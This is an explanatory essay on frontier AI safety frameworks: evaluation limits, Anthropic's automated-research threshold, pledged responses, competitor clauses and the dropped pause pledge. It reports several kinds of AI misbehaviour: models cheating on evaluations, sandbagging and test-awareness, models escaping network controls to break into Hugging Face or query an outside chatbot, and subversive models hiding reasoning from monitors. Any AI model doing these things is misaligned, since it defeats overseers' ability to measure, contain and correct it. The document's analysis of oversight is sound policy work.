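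Tests can also overestimate a model's abilities, because a model that finds a loophole in the marking may pass without doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. A developer that doesn't read the transcripts will mistake such passes for real ability.

Deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises a test is harder to spot than cheating, because it looks like an ordinary failure rather than a suspicious success. METR used the same review of GPT-5's reasoning to look for this and concluded that it was unlikely. METR also gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test in roughly one in eight transcripts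 from an automated audit of its behaviour. That audit examined conduct, not dangerous skills, and noticing a test is very different from deliberately failing it. However, testers who read a model's reasoning will miss any suspicions that it does not write down.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model passes forty-nine of fifty tasks, the test can't distinguish it from a far more capable one. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by that summer. A high score on an easy test doesn't show that a model has crossed a demanding threshold, but it leaves the company without a low score to cite as evidence that the model hasn't.

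Anthropic has turned to indirect measures instead. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the company's published index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. At the level called "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share of work at that level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk in such measurements. The index also doesn't measure the pace of research, which could stay the same while Claude took over more of the work.

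Developers can also ask their staff how much a model speeds up their work, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In informal Slack emoji polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that this was twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

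A post from the nonprofit Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, argues that even a fourfold gain is very unlikely. Taken literally, such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. Employees estimating their gains may well be thinking of the tasks on which the model helps most, or of work they would never have attempted without it.

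The remaining problem is that a developer needs several new models to confirm that progress has sped up, because one strong model might be a lucky jump. For example, a company might finish a model every three months and need three models to be confident of a new trend. If its rate of progress doubles in January, it will not be confident of the change until September, when it will have made as much progress in nine months as it used to make in eighteen.

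Outsiders wait even longer, because they usually see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He writes that one could still argue from the public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

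### Anthropic's automated-research threshold in 2026

Anthropic faced nearly all of these problems in 2026 when it had to decide whether AI had doubled its rate of progress, which is one of the two ways to meet its threshold for automated research.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because of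 its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that by then the company had an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". In the public version, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

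The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. The public wording was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

METR worked from the private version, and its review of 5 November called a crossing by 15 July plausible. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". As with the nine passes in fifty, the estimate is below the threshold, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 0.03. Anthropic's policy did not require it to rule out a crossing, so the uncertainty favoured the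 company. Under such a requirement, it would almost certainly have had to treat the threshold as met in August.

On the same day, METR released a broader study of Anthropic's pace up to October. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and internal forecasts, and interviewed about fifteen staff. They did not try the unreleased models.

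Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was that a combined score from many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks alone therefore cannot show whether the rate of progress had doubled.

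The policy counts a doubling only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, a figure it called subjective. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher described trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

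METR's "twice as fast" also differs slightly from the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which compares progress with what the company would achieve without significant help from AI. If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. The current rate is about 1.7 times that, short of a doubling. But if the new rate is really 3 and AI still supplies 80% of the increase, the rate without AI is 1.4 and the ratio is about 2.1, more than a doubling. Both cases are within the range that METR would not have found surprising.

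This may be one reason why well-informed people disagreed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, read the findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could do little to settle the matter. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who is far more worried, also wanted much more and better evidence.

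McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

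The answer came sooner, in papers for the company's share offering. The original filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October, and Zinner compared it with two later versions. In the original, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The 10 November version contained the determination itself, which Anthropic said did not rest on its observations of existing models.

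Anthropic's newest released model is Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card bears the date 9 November. In the card, the company said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the filing covers a trend across many, including some that did not exist yet. Still, a reader who saw only the card could have misunderstood the company's position.

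There is a good argument for acting on a forecast. Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one acceleration only afterwards, and a company that waits for a clear benchmark trend may be too late to prepare for the research it was worried about. Under the policy's wording, forecasts can also only make Anthropic more cautious, because it cannot use an optimistic one to dismiss a doubling it has already seen.

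But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its motives are also hard to judge. Companies can be sued for leaving important risks out of a share prospectus, which is a reason to declare a crossing in a close case, but a declaration also brings duties under Anthropic's own policy, which may make it hold off.

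Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was still the August risk report.

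## Choosing the response to a crossing

Frontier safety frameworks mostly prepare for a model crossing a capability threshold, but three other events can be just as dangerous. A model may fail an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developer intends. A safeguard may prove weaker than the developer claimed. A test may also turn out to be invalid, so that nobody knows whether the model has crossed a threshold.

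These events need different responses. If the imaginary developer's model really helps novices make weapons, misuse filters are a good answer because the danger comes from users. Filters do very little if staff catch the model tampering with its own test results, because the model itself is the danger and is already running inside the company. If a stranger breaks the filters nine days after release, the developer has to repair the product or withdraw it. Its pledge covers neither step, since it only required that hired attackers fail to break the filters before release. If the test questions turn out to have been in the training data, the developer needs a new test and a rule for what staff may do with the model until the results are in.

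### From more testing to a halt

| Response | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | A decision based on poor evidence | Every danger, unless the model is on hold meanwhile |
| Notice to a board or government | Executives keeping a problem to themselves | Every danger, unless the recipient acts |
| Misuse filters | Most dangerous requests from users | Theft, insiders and persistent attackers |
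| Limits on who gets access | Use by strangers | Theft, and misuse by approved customers |
| Protection of the weights | Theft, after which the thief could remove the filters | Misuse through the product itself |
| No release | Misuse by customers | Theft, insiders and the model's own actions |
| No internal use | Misuse by staff, and harm through the company's own systems | Theft, and accidents in training or testing |
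| A halt to training | A more dangerous version of the model | Theft or misuse of versions that already exist |

The list runs roughly from mild to severe, but a severe response does not include all the milder ones. For example, a company that halts training but keeps selling its existing model has taken the most disruptive step without changing what its customers can do. A pledge may therefore need several of these responses at once.

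Even the milder responses to a crossing can be expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's tighter monitoring during development at 20%.

Developers can also change the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a finished model "unlearn" it. If that works, the model may fall back below the threshold.

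The most common pledges let a developer release its product. METR compared twelve frameworks and found deployment measures in all of them, protection of model weights in eleven, and capability thresholds in only nine. Even OpenAI's top rating, "Critical", doesn't rule out a release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws.

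### What the three largest developers pledge

OpenAI has the most explicit rules for what to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. A model rated High in biology needs strong protection for its weights and, before release, filters against misuse. The company promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

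In biology, Anthropic responds by keeping its existing protections or adopting better ones. These include filters at least as robust as its first version, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways round the filters. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. Under the plan, the company applies measures chosen in advance and may pause deployment or development if those measures seem inadequate. Before general release, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The comparison predates version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, so the details may have changed.

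The frameworks give much less guidance on how to respond when a model fails an alignment test. OpenAI's framework has a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", for models that deceive their overseers or plant weaknesses in the code meant to contain them. If such a model is also High or Critical in biology, cybersecurity or AI research, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards hold up against that behaviour. If the model is below High in all three, the category requires nothing. This is partly reasonable, because a weak model that lies can do only limited damage, but a developer that does nothing about the deception may train the same behaviour into a stronger model.

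Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings also depends on what a model could do. A model meets it if it has enough access, trust and skill at subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic then reports on the model's capabilities and tendencies, Anthropic's monitoring, and the overall risk. The policy doesn't specify a response to a bad alignment result, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no specific commitment applies. Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth is also based on ability.

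When a safeguard proves weaker than claimed, OpenAI promises to check the information and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the product in the meantime. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its latest risk report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Those reports come out every three to six months, so a failure in the week after one appears could go unreported for nearly six months. Anthropic also promises to make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

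OpenAI has the clearest rule for tests that are invalid because a model deliberately underperformed. Testers must find a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true score. If the model that passed nine tasks out of fifty was holding back, and staff estimated that it could have passed at most twenty-two, they would have to treat its score as 44%, above the 40% at which the imaginary developer thinks models become dangerous. For other faults, such as leaked questions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, but the part of the framework that describes this step does not limit what staff may do with the model in the meantime.

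Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, but its policy doesn't specify a response when a test fails for this reason. Google DeepMind's stealth level partly covers the problem, because a model can reach that level when the company "cannot rule out" the danger.

| Trigger | Developer | Pledged response | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability crossing | OpenAI, High | Protect the weights; add misuse filters in biology and cybersecurity | Weights during development, filters before release |
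| Capability crossing | OpenAI, Critical | Halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | Development |
| Capability crossing | Anthropic, biology | Keep or improve current protections, and extend them to more uses for novel weapons | Continuous |
| Capability crossing | Anthropic, automated research | Security research, wider logging, alignment checks and a reviewed risk report | Development and internal use |
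| Capability crossing | Google DeepMind (2025) | Response plan, with a possible pause; approved safety case | Plan from the alert threshold, safety case before general release |
| Failed alignment test | OpenAI | Show that safeguards withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical | Before release at High, during development at Critical |
| Failed alignment test | Anthropic | Report the model's tendencies and the overall risk | Risk reports |
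| Weak safeguard | OpenAI | Check the information and review the safeguards | Whenever evidence appears |
| Weak safeguard | Anthropic | Report noteworthy deviations from described practice | Usually a later risk report |
| Weak safeguard | Google DeepMind (2025) | Possible pause if measures seem insufficient | Deployment or development |
| Invalid test | OpenAI | Better elicitation or a cautious upper bound; deeper research | Usually before release |
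| Invalid test | Anthropic | None named | None |
| Invalid test | Google DeepMind | Assume the stealth level if the company cannot rule it out | When it assesses that level |

### Why High acts before release and Critical during development

OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. At the High level, harm usually requires someone outside the company to use the model. A terrorist who wants to make a known toxin gets no help from a model that OpenAI hasn't released, unless he steals it. The company therefore has to protect the weights from the start but doesn't need misuse filters until release.

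At the Critical level, keeping the model inside the company is no longer enough. A superhuman research agent could speed up AI development even if no customer used it. A model that can break into well-defended systems could attack the systems that contain it, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. If the company added safeguards only at release, it would be exposed to these risks while it trained and used the model itself.

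Cyberattacks fit this division less neatly. Even a model rated High for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can get past sandboxes (restricted environments) and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. For AI research, a High rating requires only security controls.

A weakness in this arrangement became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models bypassed the controls separating them from the internet during an internal cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical until September, so the danger during development came before the rating meant to guard against it. The UK's AI Security Institute has since written, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks are emerging earlier,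 during development.

Read literally, the framework lets OpenAI resume development after a Critical halt once it has "specified" adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Another part of the framework mostly prevents this by requiring a Critical model to have sufficient safeguards during development. But the 2025 document doesn't set out the Critical standard, and OpenAI said there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it was still revising the framework and described the necessary safeguards in the announcement. A company that writes the standard after building the model will be tempted to choose one that the model can meet.

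The law does not clearly fill the gap. Under OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight.

### What Anthropic will do alone

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists the measures the company plans to take itself and, separately, those it thinks every frontier developer should take. Anthropic introduced this split in version 3, in February 2026, when it also dropped its pledge to pause. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

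The two lists can differ widely. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses, and to share ideas with policymakers for detecting and responding to the worst threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to break the filters reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen model weights. That would probably require security at roughly level four on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation.

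The gap matters most for automated AI research, the threshold Anthropic declared met in November. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at this threshold is very demanding. A developer should be able to argue that its models don't make any team of users, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for its own staff, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence.

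Under its own plan, Anthropic will complete ambitious research projects on security, and will collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. It will assess its models' alignment systematically and train its internal attackers until they find more weaknesses than the participants in its bug bounty programme. It will also publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one external party. The plan does not include a halt. A separate commitment can require a delay, but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its rivals or that they all have strong safety measures.

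Much of this programme is part of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. It does not fix detailed safeguards in advance because, it says, its earlier lists of required controls for future models proved too rigid.

The split makes the policy more honest, since a promise to stop even if other developers don't would mean little if the company expected to break it under pressure. It also means that readers can't use the stronger list to predict what Anthropic will do.

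### Safety cases and stage reviews at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. This condition would apply whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents as a way to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

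Under a threshold pledge, training continues unless someone finds a dangerous capability. If continuing instead requires a safety case, weak evidence counts against the developer, because training stops unless someone can make a sound argument that it is safe to go on.

A project at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces four claims that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will assess there:

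- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its overseers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the two before it, because seeing no subversion is weak evidence if a model could hide its reasoning. Monitors may also miss a subversive model more often than an ordinary rule-breaker, because a subversive model has a reason to hide. Suppose OpenAI puts the chance that a model is subversive at 10%. If its monitors miss subversive models as often as ordinary rule-breakers, say one time in ten, the chance of undetected subversion is 1%. If they miss subversive models half the time, it is 5%. A good safety case has to justify its estimate of how often the monitors miss subversive models, as well as how often they miss ordinary rule-breakers.

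OpenAI's proposal also included specific practices, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under the proposal, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set levels of recognition that block further progress. The 2025 framework has no such response to invalid tests. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitor that automatically pauses an affected run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

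On 18 November, OpenAI described a broader system that divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it enters the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The model works offline, inside a sandbox with restricted permissions, a virtual machine and an outer network barrier. If a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, the system stops the work and alerts security staff. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that control fails, output from frontier research also stops.

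Before staff use a model for ordinary work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can spot bad behaviour. Monitoring is easier, for example, if the model writes down its intention to cheat. Before this internal use, staff also replay records of past coding work to see how the model behaves, and install the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version has. OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests before public release, including outside testing for the most capable models. After release, investigators look for misuse spread across several accounts.

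This improves on the 2025 framework's treatment of alignment. A model that fails an alignment test can be kept in the sandbox even if it is below High in every tracked area. OpenAI also says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, and will investigate a failed safeguard whether or not it caused harm. But the Japanese account gives no pass mark for any of the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which result would keep a model in the sandbox.

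IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI is now bringing safety cases into its training process, which means slower releases. OpenAI's leaders later proposed a similar condition for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal does not specify who would enforce it.

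As of 1 December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported in August. The stage reviews and safety cases are therefore set out in separate posts.

### Four questions for a pledged response

A reader can test any of these pledges by asking whether the developer named the response in advance, whether it would be enough, when it is due, and who may end it.

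OpenAI is fairly specific about how it will respond when a model crosses a capability threshold. At its High level, it requires filters and security, although the detailed measures in its appendix are only examples. At its Critical level, it names a halt but not the safeguards that would end it. Anthropic names its protections in biology and its work programme for automated research. All three companies are vaguer about how they will respond to failed alignment tests and weak safeguards, usually promising only to review, report or consider.

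Judging whether a response is enough is harder, because safeguards that look strong separately may not be strong against a patient attacker. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in a hundred. Someone who rephrases a request a hundred times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts again has a 63% chance, so the developer also needs to check who its customers are.

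OpenAI's framework calls for this kind of reasoning. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards for each, and set how effective each safeguard must be. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the combination "sufficiently" minimises the risk. No published number defines "sufficiently", so two careful groups could disagree about the same safeguards.

A deadline is easiest to enforce when it is tied to an event the developer wants. "Before release" works well because the developer can't sell the model until its filters are in place. Anthropic's security projects lack this pressure, since the policy sets no dates for them and the company can keep using its models while it works on the projects. The policy does set some firm deadlines for disclosure. Anthropic must publish an analysis within thirty days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater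 risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

The time a company takes to decide on a halt may matter more than the speed of the switch. In September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors flagged this within fifteen minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. A 35-second switch helps only if a monitor triggers it automatically or somebody on duty has permission to use it.

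Each company decides for itself when to end a response. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who make the determinations also make this decision, and Anthropic's board can change the policy itself after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, as described in 2025, an internal body approves the safety case. The imaginary developer could go further by promising to end a halt only after the outside laboratory has repeated the trial with the filters on and published a result below the threshold.

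## Exceptions and later revisions

A developer can stop doing what it pledged without breaking the pledge, either by using an exception in the text or by publishing a revised version. The imaginary developer's pledge has no exceptions and no rule about amendments. If a rival released an equally capable model without filters, the safety director would have to keep waiting for her own filters or persuade her colleagues to amend the pledge, which they could do the same day.

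### Exceptions for what rivals do

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
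- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analyst approves of the disclosure terms, partly because an official exception could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But the analyst does not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

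Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a careless rival could lower the standard without any announcement from OpenAI.

GovAI recounts that the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version broadened the exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government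 to regulate.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy began with demanding safeguards that the company could lower if rivals fell short. Version 3.0 begins with more modest safeguards, and an appendix lists when Anthropic will do more.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
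| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Strong | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In version 3.0, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that can compress two years of AI progress into one year. The promises to delay therefore don't cover a model whose only dangerous ability is helping novices make weapons.

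The table also omits what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or keeps them secret. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and because delay requires clear or strong evidence, missing information usually favours going ahead. Its November determination on automated research may satisfy half of the first row, but Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no rival was close behind.

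### The argument against pausing alone

The argument for these exceptions has four premises:

- The danger to society depends on what all developers do.
- If one careful developer pauses, the others will carry on.
- The careful developer will then lose its lead, and with it some of its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.
- The least careful developers will set the pace, so total risk may be no lower than before, and could be higher.

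How much one developer's pause reduces the danger depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who can't get help from one company's model may get it from another's, so a lone pause does little against misuse while an equally capable rival is on the market. It can do more to prevent accidents. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, independently of one another. If one of them stops, the chance of at least one accident falls from about 4.9% to 3.9%. That gain would disappear if the pause raised each of the other four's risk by a quarter, for instance because they rushed to win the departing customers.

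If Anthropic paused, other developers would plausibly carry on, but this is not certain. GovAI thinks a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem.

In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei gives an example of how delay can reduce a developer's lead. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic still remained at the frontier. The delay was also much milder than a halt to training, because the company already had the models and could offer them to selected partners.

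The last premise holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals. Most developers probably believe they are, and some of them must be wrong.

### What happens if everyone has an exception

In this hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, both have strong safeguards. Each scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 4, taking profit and safety into account. The last column gives an invented yearly chance of disaster.

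| A's safeguards | B's safeguards | A's score | B's score | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 3 | 3 | 2% |
| Keeps | Relaxes | 0 | 4 | 5% |
| Relaxes | Keeps | 4 | 0 | 5% |
| Relaxes | Relaxes | 1 | 1 | 6% |

If B relaxes its safeguards and A has promised unconditionally to keep its own, A scores 0. A competitor clause lets A relax too and score 1. A can truthfully say that its decision adds only one percentage point to the risk, but the two decisions together have tripled the risk. In a larger industry, every developer after the first could make the same excuse.

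The clause may also discourage B from relaxing. If B expects A to relax in response, relaxing gives B 1 instead of 4, while not relaxing gives it 3. But this works only if B thinks A will notice and B would rather avoid a race. A mistake can be as damaging as a defection, because if A wrongly believes that B has relaxed, A will relax and B can then invoke its own clause. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore important.

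The effect grows with the number of developers. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of relaxing its safeguards on its own in a given year, each has a 90% chance of keeping them through the year without competitor clauses. If all five have such clauses and always use them, that chance falls to about 59% (0.9⁵), because when one developer relaxes its safeguards, the others do too.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's limits how far they can fall, but only to just above the rival's level. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, two developers at 80 could both drop to 31 after a third released a model at 30, provided they judged that this added little to the overall risk. Anthropic's current promise to match competitors with strong safeguards applies only if every relevant competitor has them, so a single careless one would prevent it from taking effect.

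Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that competitive pressure drives the company's decisions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. The conclusion in its title seems slightly too harsh, because OpenAI does promise not to deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, although its own leaders decide what is sufficient. If the conclusion is right, the exception hardly matters, because there is no firm duty for it to relax.

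### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said what it would do if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready. It would pause the training of any equally or more capable model until it had the required security. If temporary measures could not make a released model safe enough, Anthropic would replace it with a weaker one, and if they could not protect the model's weights, it would delete the weights. The company expected to need replacement or deletion only rarely.

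By then, Anthropic had already loosened other parts of the policy, with a reasonable explanation for each change. In the first year it completed one round of tests three days late, and version 2.0 then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 no longer required the stricter security standard to stop sophisticated insiders. This change came in the same month that Anthropic first applied the standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk at that level.

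Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. It dropped its pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and moved protection against theft by state-backed attackers to its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from pausing. The main stated reason for the move was that pausing alone might leave the world less safe. Another reason, GovAI reports, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or a pause.

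The timing makes these reasons harder to accept at face value. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced in its policy log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

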